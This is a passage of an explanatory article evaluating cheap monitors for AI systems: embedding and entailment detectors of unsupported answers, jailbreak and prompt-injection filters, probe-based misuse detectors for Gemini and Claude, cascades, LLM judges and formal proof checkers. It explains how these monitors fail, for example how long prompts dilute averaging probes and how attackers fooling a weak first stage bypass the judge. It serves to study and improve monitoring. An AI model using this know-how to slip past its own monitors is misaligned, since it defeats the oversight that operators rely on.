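entailment score = 1 − P(the documents entail the answer's least supported sentence)

word score = the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the documents

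Sinha set the threshold using a method called conformal prediction. He sorted the scores of about 600 answers known to be unsupported and put the threshold at roughly the 30th lowest, so that about 5% fell below it. If later unsupported answers resemble these, the detector will catch about 95% of them. The method doesn't limit how many supported answers are wrongly flagged, so a detector that flagged every answer would also meet the target.

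One test used Natural Questions, a set of questions with source documents. The unsupported answers in this test were answers swapped in from different questions. The other three datasets contain errors made by language models.

| Dataset | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
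| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they usually mention something that the document doesn't discuss. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for supported answers, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. A detector tested only on swapped answers would therefore seem nearly perfect.

On HaluEval, the detector did worse than chance. It flagged every supported answer, whereas flagging 94.5% of answers at random would wrongly flag about 94.5% of the supported ones. Lowering the threshold's target didn't help much. When the detector caught 80.6% of unsupported answers, it still flagged 90.2% of supported ones. On RAGTruth, it did slightly better than random flagging, but the share of supported answers it flagged is estimated from only 65 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.2% to 94.5%.

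WikiBio provides very little evidence because about 92% of its 238 texts contain hallucinations, which leaves roughly 19 supported texts from which to estimate a false positive rate. Sinha reports an accuracy of 91.6% but acknowledges that it is misleading, since flagging every text would be about as accurate.

Some of the printed figures also don't fit the text. Sinha describes the WikiBio scores as reversed compared with HaluEval's, but the unsupported answers have the higher average in both datasets (0.162 against 0.066 in WikiBio, and 0.332 against 0.302 in HaluEval). Sinha writes that HaluEval's two distributions "nearly coincide" but gives their overlap as 28%. If the scores followed bell curves with the printed means and spreads, the overlap would be about 90%. These discrepancies make the paper's explanation of its false positive rates less reliable, but they don't change the rates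 themselves.

### Why direction is not enough

An entailment score depends on which text is the premise, so it avoids the symmetry problem, but it still failed on HaluEval. The table compares several methods that Sinha tested on that dataset.

| Method | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, BGE-base | 94.3% | 100% |
| Cosine, OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
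| Cross-encoder trained to judge relevance | 94.9% | 99% |
| One NLI model | 94.2% | 100% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The relevance model learned to find documents about a query's subject, and an unsupported answer is usually on the right subject. The single NLI model's failure is more surprising. It may fail because the score compares the document with only the answer, not the question. An answer like "U.S. Highway 60" doesn't state anything that a document could entail, and models trained on pairs of full sentences may handle it badly.

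Combining two NLI models reduced the false positive rate from 100% to 57% (confidence interval 46% to 68%), while a much larger embedding model brought no improvement. Sinha concludes that NLI fails because it measures semantic similarity, as embeddings do, but given this difference, NLI is better described as an imperfect measure of entailment.

The judge detected only 67% of the unsupported answers, so its 7% false positive rate isn't directly comparable with the other rates. Sinha estimated the embeddings' false positive rate at the same detection rate and got about 78%. The difference of 71 points is far too large to come from the choice of threshold. The judge's rate is less certain, since its confidence interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7% and an appendix gives the rate as 11%.

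Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsupported. At these rates, the judge would catch 67 of the unsupported answers and wrongly flag 63 supported ones. The embedding detector would also catch 67 but wrongly flag about 700. The two NLI models would catch 93 and wrongly flag about 510, which might be acceptable if missing an error were very harmful and checking a flagged answer were easy.

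### How far the HaluEval results generalise

According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the dataset's false answers on request in two different ways, then selected whichever was more plausible and closer to the right answer. Sinha calls these real hallucinations, in contrast to the synthetic swapped answers, but they are synthetic too, not mistakes that a chatbot made while trying to answer correctly.

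Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that a trained detector recognises errors written on request much more easily than errors that occur naturally. They fine-tuned a language model separately on each dataset. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, both of which contain natural errors. The model had probably learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer. HaluEval can therefore make a trained detector look much better than it would be in use, even though it made Sinha's untrained detectors look useless.

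They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge, and their results suggest that 7% is optimistic for judges in general. Their precision and recall figures imply the following false positive rates.

| Dataset | Unsupported answers caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 87% | about 24% |
| RAGTruth | 86% | about 20% |
| TRIVIA+ | 82% | about 29% |

This judge caught more errors than Sinha's and raised more false alarms, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they flag an answer. Both did far better than the embeddings. The judge also handled long sources better than most other methods. On TRIVIA+, its F1 score fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

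*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports a result on HaluEval that seems to contradict Sinha's. Cosine similarity separated correct from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.748 for an NLI model. But Marín compared each answer with the question rather than the source, so the cosine measured whether the answer suited the question. With two of the embedding models, the correct and false answers to the same question also had an average cosine of only about 0.1. This is odd, because such a value is typical of unrelated texts and HaluEval's false answers were selected for their closeness to the correct ones.

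The cosine did much worse on more natural errors. Marín had one non-expert make up answers, from memory, to 212 questions in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. Depending on the embedding model, the correct answer was closer to the question than the made-up one in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. The NLI model preferred the correct answer in 57.5% of pairs.

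On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, both methods tended to score false answers higher than true ones. The cosine had an AUROC of 0.365 and the NLI model 0.311. Marín attributes this partly to style, since the false answers are shorter and more confident than the true ones. The result is weak evidence against entailment checking, because a question makes no claim and so can't entail its answer. But it does show that replacing a symmetric score with an ordered one doesn't help if the detector has no source to compare the answer with.

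### Checking whether answers agree

A detector without a source can instead sample several replies from the model to the same question. The replies should mostly agree if the model has learned the answer and will probably differ if it hasn't.

Semantic entropy, an established method, uses an NLI model to group the replies by meaning, then measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Two replies belong together only if each entails the other. Kernel language entropy, a more recent version, replaces the groups with graded similarities based on the NLI model's output. Both methods run the NLI model on each pair in both orders, then combine the two outputs into a single symmetric result.

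Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, replaced the NLI model with embeddings and kept the rest of kernel language entropy. Their program samples ten replies, puts the question in front of each one and embeds the result. Adding the question matters because a reply may be a single name or number. For replies with vectors eᵢ and eⱼ, the program then computes

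weight = exp( −‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They used σ = 0.1, which is very strict. If the vectors have length 1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37 and a cosine of 0.95 gives less than 0.01. Only replies with almost identical embeddings count as agreeing.

The program treats the weights as connections in a network and calculates how heat would spread through it from one reply to another:

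K = exp(−tL), with L = D − W

W is the table of weights, D is a diagonal table with the total weight of each reply's connections, and t is the time allowed for the heat to spread, here 0.3. After rescaling K so that its diagonal entries add up to 1, the program finds its eigenvalues λ, a set of numbers that summarise the table, and computes

entropy = −Σ λ log λ

The detector treats higher entropy as a sign that the model's answer is wrong. Ten replies with identical embeddings have an entropy of 1.30. If five replies give one answer and five give another, with a weight of 0 between the two groups, the entropy is 2.04. Ten completely different replies have the maximum entropy, log 10, or about 2.30.

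Sankalpana and colleagues tested the method with six language models on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The table shows average AUROCs for separating wrong answers from correct ones, calculated from their detailed results. The arithmetic problems are from the SVAMP dataset.

| Method | Arithmetic problems | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (EGKE) | 0.802 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
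| Kernel language entropy with NLI | 0.820 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Semantic entropy with NLI | 0.827 | 0.783 | 0.792 |

On average, then, replacing an ordered NLI model with a symmetric similarity score did not hurt performance. Agreement is symmetric, so these methods would have discarded the direction that embeddings can't represent. The program also uses less compute, because it embeds ten replies instead of running an NLI model on 45 pairs, though generating the ten replies still takes a lot of compute.

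The embeddings' lead over semantic entropy is too small to mean anything, especially since Sankalpana and colleagues chose the bandwidth, σ, on the same datasets they used for the comparison. That choice doesn't seem to explain the overall result, because σ = 0.1 was best for all six models and σ = 0.2 would still have matched kernel language entropy. But 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, and performance got steadily worse at larger values, so a developer who used an ordinary, less strict similarity score might not get the same results.

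The embeddings failed to beat kernel language entropy in six of the 30 model-dataset combinations, all involving arithmetic. The answers there are numbers, and the embeddings of "The answer is 14" and "The answer is 16" may be close enough to look like agreement.

For most of the other questions, replies that differ in meaning also differ in wording. Replies that agree on a city, for example, usually contain the same name. This is probably why embeddings work here but failed in Frias's guard, which had to reject near-copies with changed meanings. An embedding detector might do much worse on long replies that differ only in a "not" or a quantity.

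Sampled answers can also agree without being supported. A model that confidently repeats the same mistake ten times will have low entropy, and Alansari and Luqman note that methods based on uncertainty often miss such errors. Correct answers can also show low agreement because they may mention different things. Chen and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, which uses an NLI model to check an answer against other sampled answers. On HaluEval it wrongly flagged only about one in ten supported answers, but on RAGTruth it caught over 90% of errors while also flagging roughly three quarters of the supported answers. A developer who has the source document should therefore check answers against it rather than rely on agreement alone.

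### Matching requests with known examples

A filter for harmful requests can store examples of such requests and block anything that resembles one of them. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a filter of this kind to find out whether English examples can help to protect models in other languages, where safety training is often weaker. Their collection, or codebook, contains 13,811 English prompts. Most are jailbreaks or prompt injections, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its safety training or its instructions. The filter embeds a request x and finds its closest match among the stored prompts c:

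s(x) = the highest cos(x, c)

If s(x) reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the request. The symmetry of the cosine is not a problem here, because the filter only has to detect whether two requests are of the same kind.

The score is a maximum, so adding an example to the codebook can raise it but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a larger codebook therefore catches at least as many harmful requests and blocks at least as many harmless ones. On one English test set, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised the detection rate from 95% to 98% and the false positive rate from 63% to 80%.

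Alanova and colleagues tested the filter on four datasets, with a codebook taken from the training part of the first. The table's second column shows how many harmful English requests the filter caught when each dataset had its own threshold, set to block about 1% of harmless requests. The last two columns come from an appendix and show results with the full codebook. The appendix doesn't state the threshold, but the results are consistent with 0.66, the value the paper proposes for all languages.

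| Dataset | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at one threshold | Harmless requests blocked at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 98% | 80% |
| Safe-Guard prompt injections | 91.9% | 94% | 2% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 80% | 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 29% | 12% |

The filter worked well on the second dataset, where most attacks follow familiar patterns. When those requests were translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, detection fell only to between 78.5% and 87.7%, so the embeddings preserve much of the information across languages. But on Aegis 2.0, which covers many kinds of unsafe content, the filter caught no more than 6.4% of harmful requests in any language, and two other embedding models did about as badly.

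Alanova and colleagues attribute the poor results to distribution shift, a difference between the stored examples and the test data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter caught only a quarter of harmful requests from the same source as its own codebook. The harmless requests in that dataset must also resemble the stored examples, which forces the threshold up. Collecting more harmful examples wouldn't separate the two kinds of request.

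No single threshold suits all four datasets. For English requests, keeping false positives near 1% required a threshold of about 0.68 on the second dataset and about 0.8 on the other three. A developer wouldn't know in advance which dataset the next request will resemble.

One of the paper's tables gives the AUROC on JailbreakBench in English as 0.618, while others give it as 0.719. The paper also reports that the filter reduced successful attacks by 96% on the first dataset, and the abstract says such reductions occur under strict limits on false positives. But in one of those tests, only about 8 of 500 harmful Russian requests got past the filter, whereas nearly 400 would have if false positives had been held to 1%. The reduction must therefore come from a much looser threshold, at which the filter would also block a large share of harmless requests.

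### Training a classifier on embeddings

A developer can train a classifier on the embeddings of harmful and harmless requests instead of looking for the closest example. Like Moghadasi's sentiment probe, the classifier can use information that has little effect on the cosine.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, trained seven types of classifier on 384-number embeddings of 13,000 harmful requests, which people had written to test an AI model's safety, and 13,000 harmless ones from a set of general instructions. The simplest classifier, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the 384 numbers and converts it into a probability that the request is harmful. The system blocks the request if the probability is at least 0.25.

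| Classifier | Harmful requests caught | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| Five nearest examples | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |

Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. The last classifier compares a request with its five closest training examples, whether harmful or harmless. It resembles the codebook filter, except that the filter has no harmless examples to compare with. The classifier did fairly well, which suggests that much of the difference between the two studies comes from the training data and not only from the method of comparison.

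Ahmed and colleagues report a 5.4% false positive rate for logistic regression. The whole check takes about 40 to 50 milliseconds. The published figure for Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, is 255 milliseconds, but it was measured on different hardware.

It isn't clear how unfamiliar the test requests were. The paper describes a test set in which 56% of the requests are harmful, all of them from sources absent from the training data. However, the published accuracy, precision and recall are possible only if about 51% of the test requests were harmful, which is the proportion in all the data combined. This suggests that the researchers split the combined data at random, in which case most of the harmful test requests came from the same source as the training requests.

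Ahmed and colleagues tested the system's gradient boosting classifier on three families of deliberately altered requests. At the normal threshold, the system caught all 60 requests in the first family, all 100 in the second and none of the 60 in the third. Detection in the second family fell to 7% without a preparatory step designed for that family. The classifier gave requests in the third family an average probability of only 0.05 of being harmful.

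Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 missed requests. The paper reports that this caused no false positives, because none of 2,000 harmless requests had a probability above 0.027. That can't be true of the harmless requests used for the main results, since about 5% of those had probabilities of at least 0.25. The true false positive rate at the lower threshold is therefore unknown. The researchers also chose the new threshold after seeing the requests it had to catch.

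### Confusing the subject with the intent

A filter that relies on embedding similarity may block both "What are the early signs of carbon monoxide poisoning?" and "Help me poison my neighbour", though the first probably comes from someone worried about a heater. Embeddings strongly reflect a text's subject, and both requests are about poisoning. The filter may also accept "Write a friendly email that gets my grandmother to tell me her bank password", because this request resembles other requests for friendly emails to grandmothers, most of which are harmless.

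Both mistakes come from treating a sensitive subject as evidence of harmful intent and an ordinary subject as evidence of harmless intent. Symmetry is not the cause, since a trained classifier can make the same mistakes from a single embedding, without comparing it with any other text.

JailbreakBench is a good test of this because each of its 100 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart on a related subject. At the single threshold, the codebook filter caught 80 of the harmful requests but also blocked 55 of the harmless ones, so it must have been detecting the subject in large part. Its false positive rate on the Safe-Guard dataset was 2%, probably because the harmless requests there look nothing like attacks.

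Ahmed and colleagues argue that their classifier recognises intent. Their evidence is that it blocked few of the harmless requests, even though some were questions about historical violence, medicine and law. But they don't report how many of these sensitive questions it blocked. If sensitive questions made up 5% of the harmless requests, the classifier could have blocked all of them and still had an overall false positive rate of 5%.

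All the harmless requests also came from one collection and all the harmful ones from others, so a classifier could score well by recognising each collection's phrasing. As with Frias's tests of wording, a convincing test would vary harmfulness and subject independently, with harmful and harmless requests on both sensitive and ordinary subjects, all written in the same style.

Even if a filter rarely makes such mistakes, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 96% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would correctly block 960 and wrongly block about 50,000, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. If the wrongly blocked requests are mostly about sensitive subjects, the errors will mostly affect people asking about illness, abuse or their legal rights.

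## What cheap monitors can use instead

A developer who needs to know whether one text follows from another has several alternatives to a cosine threshold. The costs in the table are rough because they come from different studies, models and years.

| Monitor | What it reads | Uses order | Cost per check | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine threshold | Two stored vectors | No | 768 multiplications | Matching topics, comparing sampled answers |
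| Ordered score on stored vectors | Two stored vectors | Yes | A small multiple of a cosine | Short sentences in entailment benchmarks |
| NLI cross-encoder | Both texts together | Yes | One pass of a small model, about 5 milliseconds in 2019 | NLI benchmarks, planted errors in reasoning |
| Linear probe | Hidden states of the monitored model | Yes, if the model has read both texts | Roughly 0.1% of running the model | Harmful requests |
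| LLM judge | All the relevant text | Yes | One pass of a large model, and more if it writes out its reasoning | Unsupported answers, reasoning steps |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and proof | Yes | Little for the check, a lot for the translation | Mathematics |

Comparing stored vectors takes little compute, but each vector is computed from one text alone. Cross-encoders and judges process the texts together, which takes more compute. A linear probe can draw on all the texts with little extra compute, because the monitored model has already processed the question, the source and its own earlier reasoning, and the probe only adds a small calculation on the resulting hidden states. The probe needs access to those states, so it mainly suits companies that run the model themselves.

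### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As Gemini reads a prompt, it computes a hidden state for each token. The simplest probe takes the states x from a middle layer, multiplies each by a learned set of weights w, and averages the results over the n tokens:

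score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

The monitor flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. Harmless prompts of the same kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simple probe missed 99.13% of the long harmful prompts.

Averaging explains the failure. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request averages 5 by itself, but adding 980 tokens of code lowers the average to (20 × 5 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses it. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed 87.88% of long attacks. Even if each harmful token had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens would make up only 0.2% of the total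 weight in a prompt of a million tokens.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, that is 5, however much code surrounds the request. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.34%, but its training cost 22 times as much.

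Taking the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because every extra token is another chance for one. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.23% for the selected probe. Averaging over short windows probably helps because one odd token is then less likely to trigger an alarm.

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge. In the disguised attacks, another Gemini model had rewritten a harmful request as part of a story.

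| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

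The weighted error makes all four detectors look better at catching attacks than they are, because it mostly measures false alarms on ordinary prompts. Those false alarms matter a great deal when nearly all traffic is harmless. The paper says each one counts 10 times as much as a missed attack, but its published totals fit a ratio of 25. Across all five sets of attacks, including known jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 16.5% of attacks on average and Flash missed 11.5%.

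The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two in a system that accepts a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends the rest to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the system had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The prompts sent to Flash were presumably shorter than average, since 8% of the prompts accounted for only about 2% of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

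Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini. The findings only cover detecting misuse in users' prompts, and none of the tests measured whether probes can recognize valid arguments. A developer could train a probe for validity in the same way, but it might learn to detect plausibility instead. The results on long prompts also suggest that a probe trained on short syllogisms could easily miss one invalid step in a long chain of reasoning.

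### Anthropic's reuse of hidden states

Anthropic published similar work on detecting requests for dangerous information in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Their simple averaging probe also did badly, scoring below the smallest separate classifier they tried. A better version used the highest value of a running average of the token scores, weighted toward recent tokens. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, while the probe itself used around 0.1%.

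They also copied the main model's last layer and retrained the copy as a classifier. This performed about as well as a separate model that uses 25% as much compute as the main one, but added only about 4%. The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the main model's design secret. Both methods save compute by reusing nearly all of the main model's computation.

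Anthropic's later system combines a cheap detector with a more expensive one, an arrangement known as a cascade. The first stage screens everything and sends suspicious cases to the second, which makes the final decision. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check at each stage and f is the share of cases sent on, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger model on everything, and the smaller model accounted for 77% of that. Replacing the smaller model with a linear probe removed most of that expense. The final system cost one fortieth as much as an earlier design in which a single classifier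 read every conversation. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and says that it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use on another Claude model.

### What a first stage can hide

Cascades could make it practical to check reasoning with an LLM judge, but only if the first stage detects the right kind of error. Suppose a monitor must check 10,000 reasoning steps, 100 of which are invalid. The judge catches 90% of the invalid steps it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the valid ones. A good first stage sends the judge 90% of the invalid steps and 10% of the valid ones. We assume the two stages make mistakes independently.

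Now suppose the first stage is instead a similarity gate, which sends on only the steps that seem unrelated to the problem. Of the 100 invalid steps, 20 are off topic, and the gate sends on 18 of them. The other 80 are on topic, so the gate sends them on at the same 5% rate as valid steps, which adds 4 invalid steps and 495 valid ones.

| First stage | Invalid steps the judge reads | Valid steps the judge reads | Invalid steps caught | Valid steps flagged |
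|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 90 | 495 |
| Good first stage | 90 | 990 | 81 | about 50 |
| On-topic filter | 22 | 495 | about 20 | about 25 |

The good first stage reduces the judge's work by 89% and the false alarms by 90%, while missing nine more invalid steps. With the on-topic filter, the system misses about 80 of the 100. A better judge would hardly help, because even a perfect one would catch only the 22 invalid steps it reads. If the first stage sends on a share d₁ of the invalid steps and the judge catches a share d₂ of those, then

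share caught = d₁ × d₂ ≤ d₁

In use, the on-topic filter could easily look better than the good first stage, because the judge reads about half as many steps and raises half as many false alarms, and the 78 invalid steps that the filter accepted don't appear in any list of flagged cases. A developer can look for them by sending the judge a random sample of accepted steps. A sample of 500 would contain about four invalid steps and about 25 valid ones that the judge would wrongly flag, so someone would have to read the flagged steps. This could reveal the problem but would measure it only roughly.

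A low cosine can still be a useful reason to send a step to the judge, as long as a high cosine isn't a reason to skip it. For example, the monitor could send any step that either the good first stage or the similarity gate flags. The judge would then have more to read, but the gate couldn't prevent any step from reaching it.

Deliberate attacks make a weak first stage more dangerous, because an attacker who can reliably fool it never has to fool the second. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone, because the first stage screened out cases that the stronger model would have wrongly flagged. They warn that this advantage may disappear when attackers adapt.

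### The limits of judges

The judge in this example catches 90% of the invalid steps it reads, but a real judge's accuracy depends heavily on the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question whose answer a program can't check.

A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The models' results are uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so even the best model may have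 done little better than guessing.

Fable 5 did better on 74 comparisons between proposals written for different research questions, getting 69% right. If these are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well such proposals answer the question. A judge can therefore overvalue relevance too, even though it reads everything in order.

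Research judgment is much vaguer than logical validity, and language models do far better on syllogisms. But a monitor for an AI system that does research would need to assess both, and a judge that checks logic well may not be able to tell whether an experiment is worth doing.

### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid without relying on anyone's judgment. In Lean, a widely used checker, a person or a language model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, even if it sounds odd. A rejection doesn't rule out the conclusion, because a better proof might fill the gap.

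Most of the cost is in translating ordinary reasoning into formal language. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 Claude agents to translate a graduate mathematics textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean. The work took a week and cost about $100,000, or roughly $200 a page and $300 for each of the 340 main theorems and definitions. Counting minor ones, the translation contains about 5,900 theorems and definitions, at an average of $17 each. These costs are low compared with expert labour but far too high for a monitor that checks millions of steps a day.

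Difficult proofs cost more. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, generating about six billion tokens. Those tokens would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Checks that share material can also share a translation. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to choose among several answers to a mathematics problem. The system translates the problem once and then substitutes the other answers, rather than translating it again for each one. With eight answers, this reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4 on average, and it improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons. A monitor could translate a problem once and reuse the result for every step of a solution.

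A correct formalisation has to pass Lean's checks, but a wrong translation can pass them too, as *Beyond the Library* (2026) notes. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gives an example from a logic textbook. One of the book's rules lets us conclude that something is true of everything if we have proved it for an arbitrary individual. The first translation left out the conditions that make the individual arbitrary. Lean accepted the definition, although it would let someone infer "every patient is in pain" from "this patient is in pain". Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, assumptions and central theorems.

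People therefore still have to review a formalisation, but they have much less to read. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that for a typical paper, people would need to check only a few dozen lines of definitions and final statements, since the kernel checks the proofs. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could compare the statement with one already in Lean's main library, but an ordinary reasoning step has no such reference version. In the textbook project, LLM agents judged whether each formal statement matched the original, which the proof checker couldn't do.

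### Testing a monitor before use

None of these options is reliable enough to use without testing it on the kinds of mistake it has to catch. The table lists a basic set of tests for a monitor that checks whether an answer follows from a source.

| Test | Source | Answer | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The nurse gave the patient morphine | The nurse gave the patient a painkiller | Accept |
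| Reversed pair | The nurse gave the patient a painkiller | The nurse gave the patient morphine | Reject |
| One-word reversal | The nurse gave the patient morphine | The nurse denied the patient morphine | Reject |
| Changed quantity | The dose was 5 mg | The dose was 50 mg | Reject |
| Faithful rewording | The nurse gave the patient morphine | Nursing staff administered an opioid, namely morphine | Accept |
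| Related but unsupported | The nurse gave the patient morphine | The patient was in pain | Reject |

Reversed pairs are a quick test of whether a monitor uses order. To test whether it relies on wording, a developer needs both one-word edits that reverse the meaning and rewordings that preserve it, because a monitor could pass on the edits alone by rejecting everything, or on the rewordings alone by accepting everything. If the monitor checks reasoning steps, the developer should also vary validity and plausibility independently, and hide some invalid steps in long solutions.

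The test set must not be solvable by shortcuts such as comparing sentence length or word overlap. In half of the reversed pairs, the more specific sentence should be the shorter one, as in the morphine example, so that a program that counts words scores only 50%. Both the acceptable and the unacceptable answers should include some that share many words with the source and some that share few. The developer can then score the same test set using length alone, and again using word overlap alone. If either does as well as the monitor, the test gives no evidence that the monitor detects anything more.

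People who didn't build the monitor should write the final test, as Frias advises after his repaired gate worked on his first set of texts but failed on another. The developer should choose the threshold on one set of texts and keep it for the next. Frias has released his test texts and a program that runs his audit offline with a single command, but a developer would still need examples from their own application.

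The developer should report results separately for each kind of mistake, since a monitor that catches every negation but no changed quantities could still have a respectable average. Each kind also needs plenty of examples. If a monitor makes no mistakes on 30 one-word reversals, its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 examples and no mistakes, that limit falls to about 1%. If the monitor is a cascade, the developer should test the whole system, because testing the judge alone won't show which mistakes the first stage lets through.
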